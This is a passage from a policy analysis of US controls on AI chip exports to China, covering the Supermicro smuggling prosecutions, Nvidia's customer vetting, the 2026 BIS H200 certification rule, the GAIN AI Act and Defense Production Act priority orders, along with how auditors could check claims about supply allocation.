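| Ting-Wei Sun | Outside broker in the $2.5 billion case | Pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026 |
| Yih-Shyan Liaw | Supermicro co-founder, then a director and senior vice president | Pleaded not guilty, with trial due in March 2027 |
| Ruei-Tsang Chang | Manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office | A fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges in March 2026 |
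| Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English | Accused of arranging the orders in the Thai case | Charged in March 2026 |

Sun admitted conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. His plea doesn't establish that Liaw or Chang is guilty, and Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Ron Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that the judge rescheduled Liaw's trial, originally set for November, after Liaw's lawyer revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro.

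Supermicro hired an outside law firm and a forensic accountant to investigate. According to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation*, they reviewed the sales in the indictment and a selection of other customers' purchases, and found no evidence that any current senior manager had known of the alleged scheme. That finding doesn't cover the defendants, because Supermicro had already cut ties with them. The company dismissed several employees in August 2026 and adopted all the investigators' recommendations for its export checks. The Gujarat experiment is a reason to be cautious about the review, because Supermicro paid for it, but a company that has received a grand jury subpoena takes a big risk if it publishes a false finding.

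### How Nvidia tightened its checks

Nvidia's checks have become much stricter since the Supermicro charges. *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026) described tougher scrutiny of servers in July, after prosecutors in Taiwan had detained people in a related investigation. Later that month, *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Nvidia had more than halved its list of Asian customers cleared to buy AI chips and toughened its vetting in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan.

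In November, a week after the new licensing rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told server makers, including Dell and Supermicro, to stop shipping machines with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. It wasn't clear whether the halt was temporary, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026). The companies were still working out how to comply.

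On 3 December, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee about other changes at Nvidia. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), lists a new chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on national security and export controls. Nvidia has also introduced Fleet Intelligence, a technology for detecting smuggled chips, partly by helping to locate them.

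None of this shows yet that the new checks work. The customers Nvidia removed from its list may be smugglers, honest companies with poor paperwork, or a mix of the two, and Nvidia would have to follow up on them to find out.

### What Huang told the Senate

Huang told the senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. He said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer that it believed was diverting them to China or would divert them there.

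This is a claim about what Nvidia believed, so an auditor couldn't test it by locating the chips. Huang's statement could still be true even if all of them were found in Shenzhen. An auditor would need to know what Nvidia's staff had seen, what they had told their managers and what the government had told them. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that a Republican senator is demanding letters from the Commerce Department that would help to establish the last of these.

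The senators focused on Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company whose imports of about 136,000 GPUs appear in Asian customs data. Huang said that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025 after visiting its data centres. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's staff got the impression that Megaspeed didn't want them to look in some of the boxes. Nvidia's general counsel then put the company on a no-ship list, according to *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (The Straits Times, 2026).

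By that account, the inspection was useful even though the inspectors couldn't see everything, because a customer's refusal to open a box gave Nvidia a reason to stop selling to it. But the refusal didn't establish whether Megaspeed had diverted any chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of misleading the public when Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion. He replied that the statement was not a lie and that he believed Megaspeed hadn't diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

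"No evidence of diversion" can mean that inspectors found every chip, or that they couldn't look in some of the boxes. A seller could make the phrase much more informative by reporting how many chips it delivered, how many its staff saw and how many they tested.

### How far a seller can follow a chip

Huang's main defence was that the supply chain is very complicated, since Nvidia's chips pass through server makers before they reach a data centre. He told the senators that no company could stop smuggling alone, and that industry and government would have to share information. According to Ron Patel, Nvidia has repeatedly said that it can't see what happens to hardware once it leaves authorised channels.

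A cloud company that goes bankrupt may sell its servers to a dealer, who sells them to another dealer in a third country. Nvidia has no contract with either dealer and no right to enter their buildings. Requiring Nvidia to track every resale for the life of a chip would be expensive and sometimes impossible, and the worst offenders would be the least likely to respond to its inquiries.

The argument is weaker for the first few steps after a sale. Nvidia was able to inspect Megaspeed's data centres and, in November, to stop Dell and Supermicro from delivering machines to their own customers. With that much control over server makers, Nvidia could also require them to report who finally receives each machine. Nvidia's accounts suggest that it already has much of this information.

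The Supermicro charges also suggest that a chipmaker can't always trust the next company down the chain. A server maker's report is useful only if its own managers aren't involved in the diversion. Nvidia could compare the report with the customer's records and send people who can recognize a working server to a random sample of sites. These checks would leave resales years later largely unchecked, but the problems with Sophgo's order and Supermicro's 2025 sales arose much earlier.

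### Two lawful buyers

Export checks can establish, with varying success, who a buyer is, who owns it and where the chips are. Suppose Alder and Cedar are both American companies with data centres in Ohio and no Chinese tenants, so their supplier needs no export licence to serve either. If the supplier sends Alder all of June's accelerators and makes Cedar wait until December, it breaks none of the rules in the table above, and BIS has no reason to ask who ordered first.

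The licensing rules also don't determine who should get the servers after a supplier rejects a customer. When Nvidia halted deliveries to four countries, it may have freed servers for buyers elsewhere. Those servers could have gone to a company that had waited since January or to a customer Nvidia had invested in.

Export rules sometimes affect who gets chips first. An American cloud company building in Malaysia may qualify for an exemption while its Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licence. An auditor recomputing the queue would need to know when each order was placed and when it became lawful to ship. Nvidia's white list creates a similar problem. Unless the criteria are written down and the same for everyone, an auditor can't tell a customer that failed the checks from one that Nvidia preferred not to serve.

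KYC rules also focus on the buyer, not on the seller's reasons for dealing with it. Huang has acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive but denied giving her confidential information. Congress has good reason to ask about espionage. But a competitor of Megaspeed that wanted to know whether personal ties had ever affected anyone's place in the queue would need records of who scheduled the deliveries and why, not a file on Megaspeed's owners and address.

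Still, these files could help an auditor of allocation. A seller that follows BIS's guidance on power and cooling will have a dated record of whether a customer's building could run the chips. Cedar needs that kind of record to show that it was ready in June. The seller probably also made the record before anyone complained about a late order.

A supplier can also use a compliance review as an excuse to delay an order. If it holds Cedar's order for three months while it checks who owns the company, the review may be genuine, and Cedar can hardly object to the supplier obeying the law. An auditor could compare how long the supplier took to clear similar customers. If Alder's review took four days and Cedar's took ninety, the supplier should be able to explain what it was checking in the extra time.

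## The US rule that exporters certify no American customer loses supply

Since 15 January 2026, a US rule has required any company that wants to export Nvidia's H200 or a similar older AI accelerator to China to certify that the sale won't delay any order from a customer in the United States. This is a displacement claim, meaning a claim about whether selling to one customer makes another wait. Most export rules don't address displacement, and this one is probably the closest any government has come to holding chipmakers accountable for how they allocate supply.

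The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to presume that it would refuse licences to sell the H200, one of Nvidia's Hopper chips, to China. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 there in return for 25% of the revenue, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). A month later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800.

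The new policy covers only exports from the United States, and BIS still applies a presumption of denial to shipments to China from anywhere else. TSMC makes the silicon in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the US before sending them to China. The detour costs money, but it lets customs officers count the chips when they enter the country and again when they leave.

### What the exporter certifies

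The rule lists nine certifications. The table groups the ones about buyers together.

| What the exporter certifies | Kind of claim | Data that would prove it | Could BIS check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many of the chips it has shipped for use in the US | Quantity | Serial numbers, server makers' delivery records, buyers' confirmations | Yes, if server makers cooperate |
| Exports won't delay US customers' orders | Displacement | The whole order book, and delivery plans with and without the exports | Partly |
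| Exports won't divert foundry capacity from chips for US users | Displacement | TSMC's bookings, the requests it turned down, its plans for any spare capacity | Partly, and only with TSMC's help |
| Exports stay within 50% of US shipments | Quantity | The US total in the first row, plus export records | Yes, as accurately as it knows the US total |
| Buyers and remote users aren't military or otherwise barred | About the buyer, not allocation | Ownership records, site visits, contracts, usage logs | Partly, and only for the day of the check |
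| A laboratory will confirm the chips' specifications before export | About the product, not allocation | Test results, a repeat test | Yes |

None of these is a rule claim or a motive claim, so an exporter could serve its American customers in any order, for any reason, and still sign truthfully.

The first certification depends on where chips end up, which an exporter's invoices may not show. An H200 that Nvidia invoices to a Taiwanese server maker may go to Ohio or Malaysia, and it counts only if it goes to Ohio. BIS could ask server makers and cloud companies to confirm their own totals, as a financial auditor would. BIS has good reason to check, because each additional chip an exporter reports as going to the US raises the number it can send to China.

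### Working out the 50% cap

Exports of a chip to China can't exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American users since the chip went on sale. An exporter that has shipped 1.6 million in the US can export up to 800,000. If it ships another 100,000 in the US, the limit for its next application rises by 50,000.

The rule's introduction applies the cap to the number of chips, while the regulation itself applies it to their combined TPP. For a chip that comes in one speed, both methods give the same limit. They would give different limits if an exporter could use its American sales of a fast version to justify exporting more of a slow one, but the regulation seems to prevent this by comparing only chips with the same specifications.

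Neither Nvidia nor AMD publishes its American shipments by chip model, so outsiders have to estimate the cap. The most careful estimate is in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. It starts with Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hoppers by the end of 2025. It assumes that roughly half were H200s and that 75% of those went to the US, which gives a cap of about 787,500 H200s. The same method gives a cap of about 29,600 for AMD's MI325X. IFP puts the combined cap between 817,000 and 1 million, to allow for higher sales or a higher American share.

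Both assumptions matter a lot. The table keeps Epoch AI's total but varies the proportion of H200s and the proportion used in the US.

| | H200s sold worldwide | Used in the US | Limit on exports to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of Hoppers were H200s | 1.72 million | 65% | 559,000 |
| IFP's estimate | 2.1 million | 75% | 787,500 |
| 60% of Hoppers were H200s | 2.58 million | 85% | 1,096,500 |

The highest limit is almost twice the lowest, and neither company has published anything that would narrow the range.

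The public can't tell from the number of approvals whether Nvidia was close to its limit. By May 2026 BIS had approved licences for 879,868 chips. If AMD's share was within IFP's estimate of its limit, at least 850,000 of those were Nvidia's. Nvidia's limit would have been 787,500 if 75% of H200s stayed in the US, but 850,500 if 81% did, which is just enough for 850,000 approvals. The cap also applies to exports rather than approvals, and an approved chip may never leave the country.

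BIS can check whether an exporter kept to the cap, if the exporter's count is honest. But keeping to the cap wouldn't show that Americans have enough chips, because the cap depends on past sales. A designer that sold a lot of H200s in the US in 2024 gets a large allowance for China even if American customers are now waiting for every chip it makes.

### Promises about delay and diversion

The exporter promises not to fill a Chinese order if doing so would delay "any existing or new orders" from customers who will use the chips in the US. The promise covers all of the exporter's advanced chips. For Nvidia, that means the H200, Blackwell, Rubin and even gaming GPUs.

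Nvidia can still export while American customers are waiting, as long as the exports don't make them wait longer. Suppose Cedar is waiting for 10,000 Blackwells and Nvidia has 10,000 finished H200s in a warehouse. Sending the H200s to China doesn't delay Cedar's order unless Cedar would have accepted H200s instead. But if Nvidia still has to make the H200s, it will use memory that could have gone into Cedar's Blackwells.

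BIS could read Nvidia's order book and see that Cedar was waiting, but not what Nvidia would have shipped without the exports.

The rule also allows for "normal lead times", which an exporter could exploit. If the shortage has stretched everyone's wait from six months to twelve, the exporter can argue that twelve months is now normal and that Cedar's order isn't late. IFP suggests that BIS ask how lead times have changed over the past 24 months, which would at least reveal the shift.

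The promise about foundry capacity is harder to check because it concerns American users of every designer's chips. Nvidia can't know whether TSMC would otherwise have given the wafers to AMD, Apple or a Chinese phone maker. IFP therefore proposes that BIS ask TSMC whether other American customers would want the capacity. During a shortage the answer will almost always be yes, but BIS still won't know which customer would have got the wafers, or when.

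It is also unclear whether "foundry capacity" includes the factories that make HBM. IFP treats HBM as one of the inputs BIS should examine. If BIS reads the term more narrowly, an exporter could use up scarce memory that AMD needed and still keep this promise.

Both promises protect only customers who will use the chips in the United States. If Cedar wanted its accelerators for a data centre in Malaysia, the exporter could put a Chinese buyer ahead of it and still sign the certification.

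### Checks on buyers and products

The certifications about buyers are closer to ordinary export controls. The exporter must confirm that the chips aren't for military use, describe the buyer's security and KYC procedures, and list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the buyer won't pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users unless BIS allows it. BIS would struggle to check this, because someone can copy a model file without moving any hardware.

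Laboratory testing is much easier to verify. Before each shipment leaves the US, an independent American laboratory picks a sample of the chips and tests whether their speed, memory and connections match those stated in the application. The laboratory can't own a stake in any company involved in the sale, and BIS can disqualify it at any time.

The exporter still chooses and pays the laboratory, as the polluting plants in Gujarat once chose and paid their auditors. A false report would be riskier here, since the H200's specifications are well known and BIS could have another laboratory repeat the test. But the only independent check the regulation requires is of the chips themselves. The laboratory doesn't look at anyone's orders, so it can't tell whether exporting the chips delays American customers.

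### How closely BIS looks

In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications, using any methods it considers appropriate. It doesn't specify which elements are relevant or how often it will check, or promise to publish the results. An exporter can also get a case-by-case review by committing to certify before it exports the chips, so BIS could approve a licence before it has any evidence to examine.

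BIS expected the rule to bring in 100 more applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. That is too little time to establish that TSMC had no better use for its wafers. Agencies have to publish such estimates for every form, often using standard figures, so this one doesn't limit how much evidence BIS can demand. But it suggests that BIS didn't expect exporters to write a new supply-chain analysis for each sale.

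The agency is also stretched. Its staff handle more than a hundred licences a day, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The agency had lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, and chipmakers were waiting months for approvals, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall*. Both articles say Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, insisted on reviewing almost every application himself.

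In November, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Stanciuc adds that two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. Both sets of reports can be true, because an official with a veto over every licence can delay some and push others through. Both rely on unnamed sources, and neither shows that any exporter's certificate was false. But officials under pressure to approve a licence quickly are less likely to spend weeks questioning TSMC.

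The government also earns money from these sales. IFP cites a reported price of $27,000 for an H200 in China, which would make the government's 25% share $6,750. If every approved chip sold at that price and on those terms, the government would collect about $5.9 billion. BIS doesn't keep the money, so its conflict of interest is weaker than that of an auditor paid by its client, but each refusal still costs the Treasury revenue.

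### The GAIN AI Act

Congress had already considered a test that would have been easier to check. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by three Republicans and three Democrats, would have required exporters to offer data-centre chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries of concern.

An exporter would have had to advertise the chips publicly and give Americans at least 15 business days to request them. Any American who requested some or all of them would have had priority if they took real steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days. This right of first refusal could have delayed an export by about six weeks.

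The exporter would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders for the same chip or for a comparable one made with similar production lines or supplies. The bill defined a backlog as any documented request that the exporter couldn't meet within standard lead times. The documentation could be a purchase order, an enforceable contract, or any other normal commercial document that stated a quantity, a price and a delivery date.

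Finally, the exporter couldn't have got a licence if it could reasonably foresee that, within 12 months, the sale would lead to a backlog or reduce production capacity for American customers. The bill explicitly took into account what the company had told its investors, so Nvidia would have found it hard to sign the certification after Colette Kress announced in August 2026 that it couldn't meet its customers' forecasts.

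| | BIS rule, in force | GAIN AI Act, not passed |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | Customers who will use the chips in the US | US persons |
| Notice to American buyers | None | Public notice, with at least 15 business days to respond |
| Main test of supply | Would the exports delay an American order? | Is any American order already late, and will the exports foreseeably cause a backlog or cut capacity within 12 months? |
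| Price | No test | Foreign buyers can't get better prices or terms than Americans |

The backlog test is easier to audit because nobody has to imagine what would have happened without the exports. If Cedar's order for June is still unfilled in September and the delay is longer than the standard wait, the designer has a backlog and can't get the licence, whatever caused the delay.

The rule would also have blocked some harmless sales. Cedar's order for Blackwells could have stopped Nvidia from exporting H200s that had sat in a warehouse for a year and that no American customer wanted. The test depends on orders, which customers inflate during a shortage. A cloud company could have made a large request without a deposit, partly to keep chips away from a Chinese competitor. The bill's sponsors anticipated this and told BIS to write rules for requests made in bad faith.

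The bill would have let exporters keep customers' identities, contract terms, delivery schedules and prices private. But an American company that asked for the chips and didn't get them would have had its own dated request as evidence, much as Samsung had its own evidence of how Broadcom treated it. Under the BIS rule, Cedar has no opportunity to object, because nobody has to tell it that an exporter has applied for a licence.

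Even so, if Cedar and Alder had wanted the same chips, the bill wouldn't have helped Cedar, because it wouldn't have authorised any federal official to choose between them.

Supporters argued that American companies shouldn't have to wait for scarce chips while Chinese competitors received them. Microsoft and Amazon backed the bill, and as two of the largest American buyers they had a lot to gain from it. Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers in order to serve the rest of the world, and that the bill would restrict competition to solve a problem that didn't exist. Nvidia had an obvious interest too, but its claim about American customers could be tested. If the claim was true, Nvidia could have signed the backlog certificate with little difficulty.

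The Senate included the act in its version of the 2026 defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final text that December. IFP sees the BIS rule's supply promises as reflecting the same effort in Congress. It also mentions the AI OVERWATCH Act, which was before Congress in March 2026. That bill, sponsored by House Foreign Affairs Committee chair Brian Mast, would let Congress review and block chip exports much as it can block arms sales. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

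### What the licence records show

Licence applications are normally confidential. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026) reports that two senior Democrats, Elizabeth Warren and Gregory Meeks, read the first H200 licence in March 2026 and said it worried them, but could not give details because of disclosure restrictions. On 19 November, Brian Mast used his powers as chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee to publish licensing records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the history of the 2018 export-control law.

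Companies applied to sell 3,444,160 chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868, or about a quarter. The approvals covered 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). In a December application, Nvidia sought to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, more than half of IFP's estimate of Nvidia's limit for all of China.

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of the total |
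|---|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 9% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 5% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All other buyers | about 608,000 | 69% |

These figures are far better than those the public had before. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent were each understood to have permission for up to 100,000 chips. Tencent's total in the records is 150,000, though this may include AMD chips.

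The records don't show that any of the approved chips were delivered, but critics have treated the approvals as deliveries. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said that over 30% of the chips sent to China had gone to companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The four companies in the table are on the Pentagon's list and account for 31% of approvals. Some of the approved buyers joined the list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), which cites Bloomberg Law.

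BIS marked the approved licences "Approved, not shipped", and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) stresses that the documents don't confirm any deliveries. A licence only permits export. The exporter still has to find or make the chips, bring them to the US and have them tested, and the buyer needs the Chinese government's permission to import them. BIS's summary is dated 11 May, so the label presumably describes their status that spring and doesn't cover later shipments.

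Later evidence suggests that few chips reached China. In July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). His statement covered both Hong Kong and the mainland, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Nvidia's accounts support his statement. Its licensed H200 sales were at most $0.9 billion in the quarter to July, which would be about 33,000 chips at $27,000 each.

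Tom's Hardware reported in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* that the two companies received some H200s in August, but that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the power to run them. Reuters reported that several large Chinese internet companies have since received about 10,000 each. By November, H200s were piling up in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approvals, and Kress said Nvidia had stopped selling licensed Hoppers to China.

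The approved buyers are a separate problem. New York Times reporters visited the addresses of two approved companies and found empty offices, and receptionists in the buildings hadn't heard of the companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. The newspaper also found that the companies' executives often had links to other firms under US sanctions for supplying the Chinese military. Liza Tobin, a former White House official, doubted that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia was doing enough to check that buyers followed the licence terms.

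An empty office doesn't prove that a buyer is a front, since a legitimate company would keep its servers in a data centre. But exporters have to describe the buyer's physical security to BIS, so somebody should have known where the chips were going. If BIS didn't catch a problem that a reporter could find by visiting an office, it is hard to be confident that it checked the much more difficult claims about American supply.

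The Commerce Department replied that the January rule imposes significant extra security requirements on applicants. Nvidia said its approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further restrictions were needed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). None of these replies addresses whether any American customer had to wait.

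### Did American customers lose chips?

IFP reaches different conclusions about chips Nvidia had already made and chips it had yet to make. For existing stock, it finds only weak evidence that American customers would lose supply. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025. Hopper sales outside China fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers moved to Blackwell.

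Prices make it harder to tell whether an export takes supply from American customers. Chinese buyers were reportedly paying $27,000 for an H200 when the online price in the US was $30,000 to $34,000, but some American customers could apparently get one for as little as $17,000. IFP counts an export as diversion if even one American would have bought the chip at the Chinese price. By that standard, almost any discount for Chinese buyers would count as diversion, and BIS could rule it out only by asking American buyers what they would pay. The price of renting an H200 also rose from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00 during 2025, so cloud companies might have found uses for some of the unsold stock.

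BIS approved more chips for export than Nvidia was reported to have in stock. Unless AMD accounted for an unexpectedly large share of the approved chips, Nvidia would have had to make well over 100,000 more chips to fill the orders.

IFP argues that this new production would almost certainly take capacity from American customers. An H200 needs six stacks of HBM, and a B200, a Blackwell GPU, needs eight of the same kind. If memory is the limit and its supply can't grow, each H200 uses memory that could have gone into three quarters of a B200. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H200, so the US would give up about 1.7 times as much computing power as China gains.

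That ratio depends on which part is scarcest. The H200 uses one large die, half of what a B200 needs. If silicon is the limit, each H200 therefore displaces half a B200, ignoring differences in yield, and the loss is only 1.1 times China's gain. IFP describes its figures as the maximum, since they assume that suppliers can't make more memory. It also notes that Amkor was reportedly packaging most of the H200s for China, which would ease the strain on TSMC's packaging lines.

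The best evidence for IFP's view is Nvidia's reported decision in early March 2026 to stop making H200s, because Beijing hadn't approved imports, and move the capacity to its new Rubin chips. Investigators of displacement claims rarely see what a supplier does when an order disappears. In this case, the capacity went to a chip in heavy demand in the US, which has about 75% of the world's AI computing. However, IFP's evidence doesn't show which customers got the extra Rubins, and Huang said later that month that H200 production was restarting.

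Kessler defended the policy on broader grounds, saying in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that selling the H200 to China "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology industry. He may be right even if some American customers have to wait longer, but in that case an exporter would be wrong to certify that none would.

Few H200s seem to have reached China, but American customers may still have lost supply, because making a chip uses up memory whether or not Nvidia exports it. By early March Nvidia had reportedly made about 250,000 new H200s for China. TSMC must have started those wafers in 2025, before the rule existed, but Nvidia could still have put much of the memory into other chips. By IFP's arithmetic, the same memory would have been enough for up to 187,500 B200s. That is only a few per cent of Nvidia's annual output, but nearly 19 times Cedar's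 order.

The exporter doesn't have to certify until it applies for a licence, or even just before the chips leave the country. By then, it can truthfully say that exporting a finished H200 won't delay anyone, because its memory is already installed. To catch the loss in time, BIS would have to ask about Chinese orders when Nvidia assigns memory to them.

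## Government powers to see order books and direct supply

BIS asked chip companies about their order books in September 2021, during a shortage that was stopping car production. Its questionnaire covered stocks, delays and customers. Answering was voluntary, and several of the largest suppliers left their customers out of their answers. The US government can also compel companies to act. It can order a company to serve one buyer before others, and antitrust investigators can demand managers' emails.

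### The 2021 questionnaire

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) contains 13 questions for sellers and 13 for buyers. For the products with the largest backlogs, BIS asked sellers to name their top three customers and estimate each one's share of sales. It also asked for typical and current stock of their top products, along with lead times in 2019 and at the time of the request. Finally, BIS asked for the "primary method" by which a company allocated supply when demand exceeded capacity. The answer would be a rule claim, but BIS didn't ask for evidence that the company followed its rule.

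BIS asked buyers to estimate how much they would purchase over the next six months if production were unlimited, and how much they expected to get. It also asked about "decommits", in which a supplier tells a customer that promised chips won't arrive on time or in full. With complete answers from suppliers and buyers, an analyst could have compared a foundry's list of customers with the purchases those customers reported. The gap between what buyers wanted and what they expected to get would have measured the shortage directly, but buyers hoping for government help had a reason to exaggerate that gap.

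Companies could mark answers as confidential and leave them out of a public version of the filing, but this didn't satisfy the suppliers. TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, said it "absolutely will not hand over sensitive information, particularly client data", according to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021). Taiwan's economy ministry said its chipmakers wouldn't give up trade secrets without their customers' consent, and an investor asked a Taiwanese court to stop TSMC from naming customers to foreign governments. KED Global's *Semiconductor shortages* (2021) reported that South Korea's trade minister raised the matter with the US Trade Representative in Paris.

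Memory makers worried that a buyer who knew one maker's stocks and prices could more easily use rival makers to bargain for better terms. They were more exposed to this than foundries because the same memory chip goes into many companies' devices, while a foundry makes each chip to one customer's design. Lee and Yang (2021), in *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data*, also quote an analyst who saw geopolitical risk in giving the US information about Chinese customers. In China, some feared Washington would use the answers to impose sanctions, according to The Japan Times (2021).

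TSMC's answer contained no customer-specific information. Samsung withheld customer information, saying its contracts didn't allow disclosure. The Israeli foundry Tower cited non-disclosure agreements and withheld its backlog and its sales for the past month, according to The Nation Thailand's *Samsung, SK hynix withhold key data in US request* (2021). ASE, a Taiwanese packaging firm, left most of its form blank but attached a data sheet that the public couldn't open, so the government may have received more than the public form shows. The US probably agreed to some of the omissions. Samsung said it had discussed its answer with the Commerce Department, and eeNews Analog reported that South Korea's finance ministry had coordinated the "level and content" of the submissions with the US.

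The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, published in January 2022, identifies a lack of wafer capacity as the main bottleneck. The department received more than 150 responses but published only combined findings. Median demand for the chips that buyers highlighted was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019. Buyers' median stock of the chips they found hardest to get had fallen from 40 days' worth to less than five. The results don't show how suppliers had divided the available chips.

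*U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices* (Shepardson, 2022) reports that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the survey had shown no evidence of hoarding. The low stocks support that for the buyers who answered. But those buyers reported their own figures, and a company that was hoarding chips could have ignored the survey, which was voluntary. Raimondo wouldn't say which companies had complied, but she said her staff would go "company by company" to get the missing information.

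The questionnaire was better at finding bottlenecks than at checking allocation. Commerce could learn from averages that factories for older chips were full, but it would have needed the names and dates that suppliers were most determined to withhold to check whether a supplier had treated a particular carmaker fairly. Political pressure may have affected deliveries more than the questionnaire did. Fang said in October 2021, before TSMC had answered the questionnaire, that the company was already "prioritizing auto customers to a certain degree".

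### How a priority order works

Raimondo had warned companies that the government might force them to answer, possibly under the Defense Production Act, a law dating from the Korean War. Section 705 of the act lets the President demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. In October 2023 President Biden used the act to require companies to report large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

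Title I of the act lets the government put its own orders ahead of everyone else's. Orders with this priority are called rated orders and have two levels, DO and DX. US procurement rules, in *Priorities and Allocations*, put DX orders ahead of DO orders and both ahead of unrated ones.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2016) requires a company that normally sells a product to accept rated orders for it, with limited exceptions, and to charge no more than it would for a comparable unrated order. If the company can't meet the delivery date, it must offer the earliest date it can meet. It can't use an existing commitment to an unrated customer as a reason to refuse.

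The supplier has to rearrange its deliveries only enough to meet the rated order's date. In the earlier example, a designer has 18,000 accelerators to ship in June. Suppose that Birch and Cedar, first and second in its queue, both have their buildings ready, and the Pentagon then places a DO-rated order for 5,000 accelerators due the same month.

| | No rated order | Rated order, queue kept | Rated order, Birch delayed |
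|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Birch | 8,000 | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| Cedar | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

The last two columns both satisfy the regulation, because it doesn't specify which unrated customer has to wait. The designer could follow its own queue and delay Cedar, or use the Pentagon's order as an excuse to delay Birch.

This displacement claim is easier for an auditor to test than most. The rated order has a date and a quantity, so Birch and Cedar can't have lost more than 5,000 accelerators to it between them. If the designer tells each of them that the government took 5,000 of its chips, an auditor who sees both letters knows that they can't both be true.

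Companies must keep records of rated transactions for at least three years, in enough detail for an inspector to see whether they complied. The Commerce Department can inspect the records and issue subpoenas. But its audits are meant to check whether rated buyers got priority, not whether the designer shared the rest of its chips fairly.

Cedar would struggle to get compensation. Section 707 protects a company from liability for damages that result from obeying the law, so the designer could break its June promise to Cedar without paying damages. That protection wouldn't cover a delay that the rated order didn't cause, so the designer has a reason to keep good records.

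Ratings also pass down the supply chain, so a designer that needs memory or packaging for a rated order must put the same rating on its orders to suppliers. But a US rating has no legal force abroad. The US government could use one to make Nvidia send accelerators meant for Cedar to the Pentagon, but not to make TSMC give up a packaging slot in Taiwan or SK Hynix ship more memory from South Korea. It would have to persuade those companies or their governments.

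### When the government divides the supply itself

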